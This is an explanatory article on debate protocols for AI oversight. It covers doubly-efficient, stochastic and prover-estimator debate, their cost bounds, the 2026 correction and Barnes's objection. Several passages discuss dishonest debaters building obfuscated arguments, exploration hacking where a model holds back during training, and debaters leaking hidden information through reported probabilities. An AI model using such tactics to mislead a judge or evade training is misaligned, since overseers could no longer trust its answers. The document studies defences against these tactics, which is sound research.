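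A small change to the task makes planting easy again. Suppose the debaters have to find an input that produces a given hash. The challenger can pick a random input, compute its hash once and present that hash as the problem. Nobody can feasibly tell the hash apart from a random string. This works because the challenger can choose the solution first and derive the problem from it, as it does when it multiplies two primes. It can't do this with proof of work, which fixes the target in advance.

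To make planting possible in general, Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered requiring that each type of problem come up in debates as often as its opposite. The challenger could then take any problem and any candidate solution. A candidate that passes the check would give the challenger a solved example of the problem, and one that fails would give a solved example of the opposite problem. But the condition would require debaters to answer questions that are too hard for them, because the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route between two points that is no longer than some limit, but deciding whether there is a route longer than the limit that never visits a point twice is NP-hard, so no fast method is known.

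Even where planting is possible, a copy can still avoid being caught by saying "I don't know". Nobody had found a useful way to formalise the similarity in difficulty that would make this answer count against the liar. When a reader raised this objection, the reply mentioned a different, forthcoming protocol with better properties, probably prover-estimator debate, which appeared the following year.

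## Doubly-efficient debate: writing out the whole argument

A liar can hide a flaw in an argument that is too long for anyone to write out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* deals with arguments that the debaters can write out in full, and for these the honest debater can always win with limited computation. The judge also needs only limited computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such a debate doubly efficient.

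### The protocol

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI a written plan for finding out. The AI has to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement. The AI predicts what an expert would say about each study, and having experts check every prediction would cost too much.

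In the debate, Alice defends the result and Bob attacks it:

1. Alice writes out the full transcript, with every study, every decision about it and every calculation.
2. Bob names one step as wrong, along with the earlier parts of the transcript that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks the step. If it is a calculation, the judge redoes it. If it is a matter of judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

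The paper classifies this protocol as debate with cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater. Its definition of cross-examination also allows the judge to read selected parts of the transcript, and the protocol uses only that part of the definition.

If Alice is honest, every step in her transcript is right. Whichever step Bob names will therefore pass the check, even if he has unlimited computation.

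Suppose Alice is lying. The plan has only one correct transcript, and hers ends in a different result, so the two must differ somewhere. Everything before the first difference is correct, so her step at that point doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Bob finds this step by carrying out the plan once and comparing the transcripts. With more computation, Alice could choose more carefully where to put the false step, but she cannot reach a false result through correct steps alone.

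This works because the debaters agree on the procedure in advance and are able to carry it out. If the procedure for the primality question is the Miller–Rabin test, Bob runs the test and sees where Alice departed from it. If the procedure is to try every divisor, Alice would have to write out about 10^308 divisions for a 617-digit number, so the debate cannot take place. Under either procedure, she cannot claim in a single line that a whole interval contains no divisor, because the judge could not check that line in one step.

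### What each side pays

In a (P, V, q) debate protocol, the honest debater needs at most time P in either role, and the judge needs at most time V and puts at most q questions to the human-judgement oracle. The honest debater has to do well against every opponent, including one with unlimited time. Predicting a human answer counts as one step of a debater's own time and does not count towards q.

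The first theorem in the paper covers any problem that a computer can solve in T steps with S bits of memory. It gives a protocol with the costs

(O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1)).

The O notation leaves out constant factors, so O(1) means that the number of questions to people stays the same however large T is.

This protocol repeatedly halves the disputed computation and doesn't need a full transcript. Alice states the contents of the memory at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half until a single step remains. An honest Bob recomputes the disputed stretch each time, which takes at most T + T/2 + T/4 + … < 2T steps. The judge reads one copy of the memory per halving, for a total of S log T. The extra factor of log T in the debaters' time again comes from keeping track of a position in the computation.

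With a full transcript, the honest debater's time is again O(T log T), but the judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to a person. The figures below ignore constant factors and assume a computation of a million steps with 10,000 bits of memory and questions of 1,000 bits.

| | Halving | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 1 million | 1 million |
| Honest debater's time | 20 million | 20 million |
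| Judge's time | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Questions to a person | at most 1 | at most 1 |

Without a debate, a person might have to judge all one million steps. At a minute each, this would take more than eight years of full-time work.

The honest debater therefore needs about 20 times as much computation as solving the problem takes. This factor is probably too high for a language model, because it reflects the bookkeeping of an idealised computer. A model that already writes out its reasoning has produced most of Alice's transcript by solving the problem, and Bob has to do the same work again.

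Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result as a debate in which "it is easier to tell the truth than to lie". Strictly, the theorem is about winning, and attempting a lie can still take far less computation than telling the truth. A dishonest Bob can name a random step with almost no computation, while an honest Alice has to write out a million steps. She still wins, provided her budget covers the whole transcript, but the guarantee no longer applies if it runs out after half a million steps. The overhead of honest play is therefore small relative to the computation needed to solve the problem, but it can be enormous relative to the computation the opponent uses.

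Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equal ability, since the honest debater only needs enough compute for about T log T steps, whatever its opponent can do. It does need one truthful debater, because if Alice lies and Bob doesn't point out the false step, the judge never checks it. Chen and colleagues instead propose protocols with a single AI, which require further assumptions about the task or the oracle.

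### How little the judge has to read

The same method gives the earlier result that a judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for a circuit, a fixed network of m gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a wrong one. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits, which are Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

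A different method needs much less writing. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns pointing to the input of the current gate that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads the whole path, which is one bit longer than the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits instead of 23, but Alice no longer has to write down a million gate values.

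The general theorem concerns PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not its content. The problems in this class are exactly those for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question. To achieve this, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate and then apply the gate method to a circuit that computes the judge's verdict.

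No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, has fewer than 2^k positions that it could ever read. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must be at least log₂ n. For a million-bit question, the minimum is therefore 20, and the actual number depends on the size of the judge's circuit. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for the same question.

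Proving a much higher minimum for any particular problem would be hard. A proof that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, and computer scientists have found it very difficult to improve.

All of this limits how much the judge computes, but not how much the honest debater does. When a circuit of m gates solves the problem, evaluating each gate once is enough for the honest debater. For harder problems in PSPACE, it must also play the ordinary debate perfectly, which can take exponential computation. The proof assumes that the debaters have this much computation available. They must also know the circuit that performs the judge's computation, and nobody has such a circuit for a human judge.

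### When people disagree

The basic protocol assumes that everyone would answer a question of judgement the same way, but experts often disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model a human answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person.

This gives a liar a new way to mislead without writing any step that is plainly false. Suppose three-quarters of experts would call each of ten studies flawed, and Alice writes that all ten are sound. A quarter of experts would agree with her about any one study, but ten experts picked at random, one per study, would all answer "sound" only about one time in a million.

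The protocol for this case prevents Alice from choosing the answers. Each step of the transcript becomes a round of the debate:

1. Alice reports the probability that a person would say "yes".
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the transcript records "yes". Otherwise it records "no".
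4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute the probability.

For example, suppose Alice reports a probability of 0.75 that a person would call a study flawed, and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.71. These add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the transcript records that the study is flawed. If one copy picks its number at random and the other copy hasn't seen it, the result is random too, so a liar cannot control it.

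If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two numbers are close enough. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step determines the outcome.

Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over a long transcript. The theorem therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how strongly the final result responds to such errors:

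change in P(final answer is "yes") < K × largest change in P("yes") for any single question.

A procedure that asks one random member of a population and reports the answer has a K of about 1. K is much larger for a procedure that asks 1,000 people and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If each person's answer is certain except for a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the result is wrong 43% of the time, so K is more than 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a quantity is hardly worth computing, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

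The costs of the protocol are

(O(K² T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²)).

The judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5. A majority vote needs about 130 debates to reach the right verdict 99% of the time. The protocol saves the judge work only when K is much smaller than √T, which is 1,000 when T is a million steps. K can be as large as T, so the protocol saves no work for some procedures.

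A shared mistake is also different from random disagreement. If most people are wrong about a question, an accurate prediction of their answers is wrong too, and the debate treats it as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can cope with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### The size of the constants

The number of questions this protocol puts to people doesn't grow with T, but the proof allows it to be very large. The proof sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number. When Bob disputes a probability, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers, where log is the natural logarithm. To be sure of its own probabilities, the honest debater draws 192d² log(100T) predictions at every step. For a procedure of a million steps, this gives the following numbers.

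| | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 150 | 1,500 |
| Difference at which the judge rejects Alice's probability, 1/(4d) | 0.17 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |
| Human answers needed to settle one dispute | 19.9 million | 1.99 billion |
| Honest debater's predictions per step | 79.6 million | 7.96 billion |

Even with K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 times as many human answers as asking a person about each of the million steps. The debate saves human work only when the procedure has more than about 20 million steps. The saving then grows quickly, because settling a dispute over a trillion-step procedure still takes only 19.9 million answers.

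Most of this number comes from the accuracy the proof requires. If Alice reports 75%, the judge rejects her figure when the measured share differs from it by more than about 0.17 percentage points. The judge's estimate must be accurate to within half that margin, which takes about 1.9 million answers at 98% confidence by the usual formula for opinion polls.

A less demanding choice of d would reduce the number further. With d = 10 and K = 1, the proof still works and the judge needs about 88,000 answers. But the judge would then accept correct claims with probability only about 0.54 and incorrect ones with probability up to 0.49, so a reliable verdict would take many more debates. The published constants are therefore a poor guide to how much work a practical version would take, though nobody has shown that it would take little.

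The honest debater needs even more computation. At about 80 million predictions per step, a million steps take about 80 trillion predictions. Simply carrying out the procedure takes a million, so the overhead is a factor of about 80 million. A language model could avoid most of this by stating a probability directly instead of estimating it from repeated predictions. But the proof requires the stated probability to be within a twelfth of a percentage point of the true share of people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict human judgement, and ask whether approximate predictions would be enough.

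*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, code that Google DeepMind released in 2023, uses the proof checker Lean to prove the central claim, that the protocol is correct. The checked version takes its random numbers from outside the debate. Its constants also differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who tell readers to trust the checked ones if in doubt. The proof counts only oracle queries as time, so it doesn't cover the debaters' other computation.

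Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the protocol also leaves an honest Alice free to shift her probabilities slightly without much risk of losing. These shifts can convey information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking whether the reported probabilities keep deviating over multiple rounds. This gives the judge more work but doesn't increase the number of predictions the debaters need in each round.

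### When the argument is too long to write out

The bound of T log T can leave out the work of finding a solution. The researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps, without supplying a plan. Alice then proposes a plan and justifies it, and the debate covers the justification as well as the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their theorems to this case, and more generally to any problem whose solutions people could check with enough time. But they count the honest debater's time only after it has a solution, so the bound would not include, for example, the time spent finding a divisor of a 617-digit number.

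T also counts steps that a person could judge, which may far outnumber the model's own. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an extreme case in which T grows as the hundredth power of the number of steps the model takes. If the model took ten steps, T would be 10^100, and a bound of T log T would be useless. This is why Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as a solution for "a more limited class of problems".

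To study such cases, Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle. The human oracle H answers questions that a person could judge. The debater oracle D represents what the model has learned and can answer more questions than H. Both can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Whenever D has an answer to a question of length n, a procedure that uses only H can reach the same answer in about c(n) steps. The function c describes how much longer this human-readable version is.

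Suppose the model solves a problem in t steps, each step can put a question of length t to D, and c(n) = n. If a person is to be able to judge everything, Alice has to write out t steps for each of up to t questions, or t² in total. For t = 1,000, this is a million steps. A recursive debate with two levels promises to shorten it:

1. Alice writes out the model's own 1,000 steps, including the answers from D.
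2. Bob names one of these answers as wrong.
3. Alice writes out the 1,000 human-judgeable steps behind that answer.
4. Bob names one of those steps as wrong.
5. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With k levels she would write about k × t steps instead of t^k, so four levels would take 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

The saving depends on Bob's choice in move 2. If D can answer every question in Alice's transcript, Bob can ask D the same questions and dispute an answer that differs from hers, which takes him about 1,000 steps. But if D returns "I don't know" for all of them, Alice can still write "yes" or "no" each time. In the worst case exactly one of her answers is false and neither debater knows which, so the argument is obfuscated.

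To be sure of picking the false answer, Bob has to work through the 1,000 human-judgeable steps behind each of the 1,000 answers. That is a million steps, as many as without recursion. If he guesses instead, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Alice writes only 2,000 steps, so Bob's overhead relative to hers is about 500. The problem doesn't arise in the full-transcript protocol, because Bob can predict the human answer at every step himself.

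Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended the doubly-efficient paper by asking whether an honest debater could always have an efficient strategy, even when there is no transcript short enough to write out and simple enough for people to check. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues took up this question with prover-estimator debate, which changes what Bob has to do in move 2.

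## Estimating probabilities instead of locating the flaw

A reviewer can often tell that code contains a bug without being able to say where. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a pull request that puts all of a task's logic into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where. In an ordinary recursive debate, the reviewer has to dispute one part and will usually pick a sound one. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer only has to estimate how likely each part is to be right.

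### How a round works

Alice, the prover, defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates probabilities, and Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue.

Before the first split, Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A trusted source of random numbers then draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, each round then goes as follows:

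1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The random source draws one combination, and a rule agreed in advance works out whether the claim would be true if those answers were right.
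4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the probability Bob gave it becomes the estimate under dispute.

After the last split, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. If the judge needs a piece of Alice's evidence, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies it, so Alice can't adapt it to the path the debate took. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

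In the refund example, suppose Bob gives a 30% probability that the function returns the right amounts, and Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into three steps that all have to be right: reading the order, converting the currency and rounding the result. If Bob then gives a 90% probability that all three are right, he contradicts his first estimate. The draw will exceed that estimate by 0.6 on average, and Alice earns a reward proportional to the difference. To avoid such losses, Bob has to keep his estimates consistent from one level to the next.

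### A flaw that neither side can find

The primality debate shows why Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice again claims that a composite number x is prime and denies, for each of ten intervals, that the interval contains a divisor of x. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that x is composite, so he assigns probability 0 to x being prime. He has no idea which denial is false, so his joint distribution has exactly one false denial, equally likely to be any of the ten. He therefore gives each denial a 90% probability of being true.

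Alice earns no initial reward, since the draw never matches her answer. She also earns nothing from the first consistency check, because every combination that Bob considers possible makes x composite, just as he said. So she picks an interval and says that 90% is too low for it. Nine times out of ten the denial is true and Bob's estimate is 0.1 too low. One time in ten it is false, and his estimate is 0.9 too high. Her average gain is

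0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She would also average zero if she said that 90% is too high. If she splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob divides his 10% doubt among them, at 1% each. After six splits, his doubt about any one claim is one in a million, and Alice's average gain is still zero.

Alice could gain an advantage only by knowing more than Bob about where the divisor is. When a reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if she does, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics available, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a much stronger or very different model, he said, she could steer through arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against. The theorems build in this assumption by letting Bob run Alice's strategy as part of his own.

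### How far small errors can spread

Bob can also cast a little doubt on each of many subclaims in an honest argument. Whether this works depends on how much small errors in the subclaims change the conclusion.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 90 trials really show a benefit, and 60 of them do. Bob wants to cast doubt on the conclusion while staying close to the truth about each trial. He says there is a 20% chance that 15 of the 60 favourable results, chosen at random, are wrong. That would leave 45, which isn't more than half. His error about the conclusion is 20 percentage points, but his error about any one favourable trial is 0.2 × 15/60, or 5 points. The first error is four times the second, and no other distribution gives him a higher ratio, because the conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable results are wrong.

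This ratio is the stability of the argument, written ρ. A split is ρ-stable if, for every joint distribution that Bob could give,

error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim's probability.

A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If all 90 trials were favourable, ρ would be 2. If only 46 were, a single wrong result would overturn the conclusion and ρ would be 46. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims, because Bob can always assign his doubt to the case where just enough subclaims are wrong together to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that complexity theorists already used.

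### Why the rewards grow

The protocol fixes ρ in advance and counts the rounds down from d to 1, with 0 for the human judgement. In round k, Alice's reward is

ρ^(−k) × a × (m − p).

Here p is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and a is 1 if Alice called that estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The value of m is 1 if the draw or the human judge makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. The initial reward for a matching answer is ρ^(−(d+1)), so each round counts ρ times as much as the one before it.

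This growth stops Bob from profiting by denying something true. Suppose the drug is effective, ρ is 4, and there are two splits. Bob says the probability is only 20%, an error of 0.8. The initial reward is 1/64, so this lie reduces Alice's expected reward by 0.8/64, or 0.0125. Bob can then return to the truth at once, or he can keep his estimates consistent by passing a smaller error down to the next level. Stability limits how much smaller the error can get, and an honest Alice always pursues the subclaim on which he is furthest off.

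| Where Bob's error comes to light | Size of the error | Weight of the round | What it costs Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Second split | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Human judgement | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The error can shrink at most fourfold per level while the weight grows fourfold, so waiting doesn't help. Bob loses 0.05 for a lie that gained him 0.0125. If every round had the same weight, he would gain 0.8 at the start and lose only 0.05 at the end.

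This protection does not extend to an argument that is more fragile than the protocol allows for. Suppose x is prime, and Alice defends this honestly with six levels of ten intervals, under rewards designed for ρ = 4. Bob can claim that x is composite and divide his doubt by ten at each split. Alice then misses the initial reward of 1/16,384 and receives only one millionth, the amount by which Bob is wrong at the end. She earns almost as little as if she had been lying. Setting ρ to 10 would restore her advantage, but her guaranteed reward would then be only one ten-millionth.

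### What the theorems guarantee

The main result, Theorem 6.1, has a part for each side. In the completeness part, an honest prover can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however much computation the estimator has, if the prover has a ρ-stable argument and knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it. The prover must also work out where the estimator is most wrong, and UK AISI lists relaxing this accuracy requirement as an open problem.

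Soundness says that for every prover there is an estimator, of limited size, that keeps the prover's expected reward below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator is large enough. With ρ = 4 and two splits, an honest prover earns at least 0.0156 per debate. A prover that is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.0141 plus η, so η has to be below about 0.0016 for honesty to pay better.

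Soundness doesn't require a stable argument or subclaims that anyone can answer. A fragile argument may therefore fail to establish a truth, but it can't make lying advantageous. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the outcome in such cases is no answer rather than a false one, and the protocol would not be very useful if this happened for a large share of questions.

Theorem 6.2 combines the two parts into a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as it can. The theorem allows for slightly imperfect equilibria, where each player could still gain a little by changing its strategy. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided stable and answerable arguments exist for nearly all of them. The proof in the revised version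 puts the share of wrong answers below 5ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Of this, 2ε allows for questions without a suitable argument, ε comes from η, and 2ε comes from imperfect play. With ε = 0.01, the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly.

These guarantees hold on average over the questions used in training. On a single question, the prover may be rewarded for a wrong answer, so the payoff is useful for training, but a user can't rely on it to judge a particular answer. Li and colleagues count this as a weakness, along with the order of play. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater has one strategy that works against every opponent, but in prover-estimator debate, the estimator's right strategy depends on what the prover does, "in a potentially complicated way".

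A developer can at least tell from the average reward whether training has failed. If the reward stays clearly below 1/ρ^(d+1), the prover either gives too many wrong answers or lacks stable arguments that it can answer. A reward near this level is reassuring only if the estimator is playing well, because a dishonest prover could also reach it against a weak estimator.

### What the honest estimator pays

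According to Theorem 6.1, the estimator needs a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question and each gate may run the prover's strategy once. The powers of two come from the joint distribution. With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of answers, and the proof has to correct the estimates for all of them. This accounts for a factor of 2^(2q), and writing out the whole distribution adds another 2^q. The factor d² appears because the estimator's errors add up over d rounds, so each round has to be about d times as accurate as the whole debate.

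The formula looks moderate until one substitutes a value for η. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), and η has to be small compared with that. The proof of Theorem 6.2 therefore sets

η = ε/ρ^(d+1), so that 1/η² = ρ^(2(d+1))/ε².

The size of the circuit becomes

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² · ρ^(2(d+1)) / ε²).

The theorem implies that each further level multiplies the estimator's bound by roughly ρ², while the number of leaves grows by a factor of q. If q stays constant, the bound eventually falls below q^d only when ρ² is less than q. With ten subclaims per split, the full tree grows tenfold per level, while the estimator's bound grows about fourfold for ρ = 2, ninefold for ρ = 3 and sixteenfold for ρ = 4. The method therefore gains nothing over reading the whole tree once ρ reaches about 3.2.

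Splitting each claim into more subclaims doesn't solve this. The drug example has q = 90 and ρ = 4, and 16 is far below 90, but 2^(3q) is 2^270, or about 2 × 10^81.

Even in favourable cases, the gain appears only in enormous trees. With ten subclaims per split, ρ = 2, a question of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01, the formula without its hidden constant gives about 6 × 10^22 gates for a tree of depth 6, which has a million leaves. The number of gates drops below the number of leaves only at a depth of about 53, when the tree has about 10^53 leaves.

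These figures are upper limits for the hardest case and do not predict what a practical estimator would need. In the primality debate, Bob only has to divide his doubt by ten at each split, but the bound has to cover every strategy Alice might use, including arguments that mix easy and hard subclaims so that the right estimate varies between subclaims. UK AISI has asked researchers to remove some of the factors or prove that they are needed.

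The bound is the prover's own computation multiplied by a factor that, unlike the computation needed to find the flaw, doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. The estimator never has to find the hidden divisor, whether it has 10 digits or 300, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing harder problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two sides' effort comparable in this sense. The factor can still be very large, though, and the honest estimator has to do that many times the prover's computation even when the prover's argument takes little.

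### An estimator that exists but cannot be constructed

The cost of running an estimator is different from the cost of finding one. Theorem 6.1 limits only the first. The proof describes how to build the estimator for a given prover:

1. Start with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, made up of a few calls to the prover, that can tell answers drawn from these estimates apart from the true answers, on average over all questions.
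3. If there is one, shift the estimates so that the test no longer works as well.
4. Repeat until no such test has more than a very small advantage.

Computer scientists call the result outcome indistinguishability, meaning that the prover can't compute anything that reliably distinguishes the estimates from the truth. The prover therefore can't predict whether an estimate is too high or too low, so it can't gain much by claiming either.

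Online gradient descent, the method used to make the shifts, guarantees that the process ends after a limited number of steps. The finished estimator only has to apply the list of shifts, so running it takes little computation compared with constructing it. But choosing each shift requires comparing the estimates with the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure "cannot be run". Anyone who could run it could compute the true answers directly and would not need a debate.

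UK AISI thinks a proof of this kind probably requires an exponential-time procedure, and has asked for either a proof that it does or a counterexample. It has also asked for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time procedure would be enough.

The proof shows only that estimates the prover can't beat exist, so training has to find them. The estimator must learn them from its rewards, without being given the true answer to each subclaim. Those rewards come from consistency checks at every level and a human judgement about the one claim at the end of the path. Gradient descent on a large network may well do this better than the worst case suggests, but the theorem doesn't specify how many debates it would take.

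The small rewards make this harder. With ρ = 4 and six splits, an honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/16,384, while a single final judgement can give a reward anywhere from −1 to 1. Training has to average over many debates to detect such a small difference. This is still better than random choice in an ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims per split, which exposes a flaw once in a million debates.

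The order of play also matters in training. The proof fixes the prover's strategy first, then builds the estimator by running that strategy repeatedly against itself. If the prover then changes, the guarantee no longer covers the old estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The prover should learn only from debates in which the estimator is already close to its best response. Otherwise training may reward a dishonest argument merely because the estimator hasn't yet adapted to it. The extra estimator updates add to the computation needed for honest play.

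In practice, the estimator could be a language model that reads the prover's argument step by step and answers whether each claim seems true. The estimate would be the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", or the share of "yes" answers when the developer asks several times. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that in small models trained with five estimator updates per prover update, the estimates did not reliably become more accurate.

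A model might also avoid its best arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The theorems don't cover this because they assume that players respond as well as they can. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests several checks. One is to stop training the prover but continue training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the prover wasn't holding back. A noticeable fall would show that the estimator had been far from its best response. But an estimator that fails to improve may be stuck, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether it is.

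### The correction of 2026

The June 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 revision replaced the definition and changed the rewards and the computational cost to match.

The old definition used two numbers, ε and ρ, with ρ below 1. Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim in turn, given the answers already drawn. An argument counted as stable if the conclusion's probability changed by less than ρε whenever each estimate was off by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers were. The theorem used ρ = 1/2, so the error in the conclusion had to be less than half the error allowed in each subclaim.

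The drug example shows why it matters whether a definition covers linked errors. Suppose Bob assigns each of the 60 favourable trials a 5% chance of being wrong. If he treats the errors as independent, the chance that at least 15 trials are wrong is about one in five million, so the conclusion is almost certain. But he can also link the errors, so that either none of the trials is wrong or 15 are wrong together. Each trial still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now has a 20% chance.

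The old definition doesn't limit the damage from linked doubts, because it covers only estimates that are always close to the truth. Once the draw has produced several wrong trials, Bob's estimates for the next ones are far off. This happens in only a fifth of the draws, so Alice would see nothing wrong in most debates. The new definition uses Bob's total doubt about each subclaim and allows for any links between them. This is why Bob now gives a joint distribution and ρ is now at least 1.

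The correction weakened the result. In the old theorem, the full tree could have n^c leaves, where n is the length of the question and c is any constant, and the honest prover's advantage would still be about 1/n. For 1,000-bit questions and c = 3, the tree could have a billion leaves and the advantage would be about one in a thousand. In the corrected theorem, the advantage is 1/ρ^(d+1), so it depends on how robust the argument is at every level. The estimator's circuit also grew from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q). The correction kept soundness for fragile arguments, the use of probabilities and the recommended order of training.

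### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes commented on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving soon after it appeared. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

The objection is that the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but doesn't help honest debaters whose arguments look obfuscated. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. But in the 2019 experiments, honest debaters also needed long arguments that a single mistake would invalidate. Barnes had always seen the task as telling these honest arguments apart from dishonest ones, and didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples. The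 theorem's completeness result doesn't apply to these honest arguments because they aren't stable.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The participants in the 2019 experiments may not have tried hard enough to use independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a protocol might be able to distinguish cases where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, as with the proof of the Miller–Rabin test. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

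Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more experiments with human debaters and to build datasets that test for obfuscation, because Irving thought most experiments since 2019 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher there, was less ready to concede. Pfau argued that even if Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should be news to most people who worry about obfuscation. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that a proof that small estimators exist is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that the main point was the unsolved examples.

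Both are right, but about different questions. Before this work, it was unclear whether any recursive protocol could stop a debater with limited computation from benefiting from an obfuscated argument. This one can, at least once someone has found an estimator. But a developer wants answers to particular questions, so it also matters how many true claims have stable arguments.

The 2025 version of the paper gave one way to construct such arguments. If every human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, the debaters can replace each judgement with a majority vote over its evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The paper proved that an argument built this way is stable under the old definition.

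However, the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset look like ten pieces of evidence but should count as one. If the debaters vote over them as if they were independent, the vote may give a different answer from the original judgement, and the debate will then support that answer. So although soundness itself doesn't require stability, obtaining stability this way makes safety depend on independence. UK AISI considers this especially worrying for human judges, who tend to have similar biases.

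Many arguments also contain at least one step that a vote cannot support. For example, a debater may first have to decide what a vague question means, and if the debater misreads it, all the later evidence will address the wrong question. The theorems assume that such fragile steps are known to everyone, including the estimator. UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

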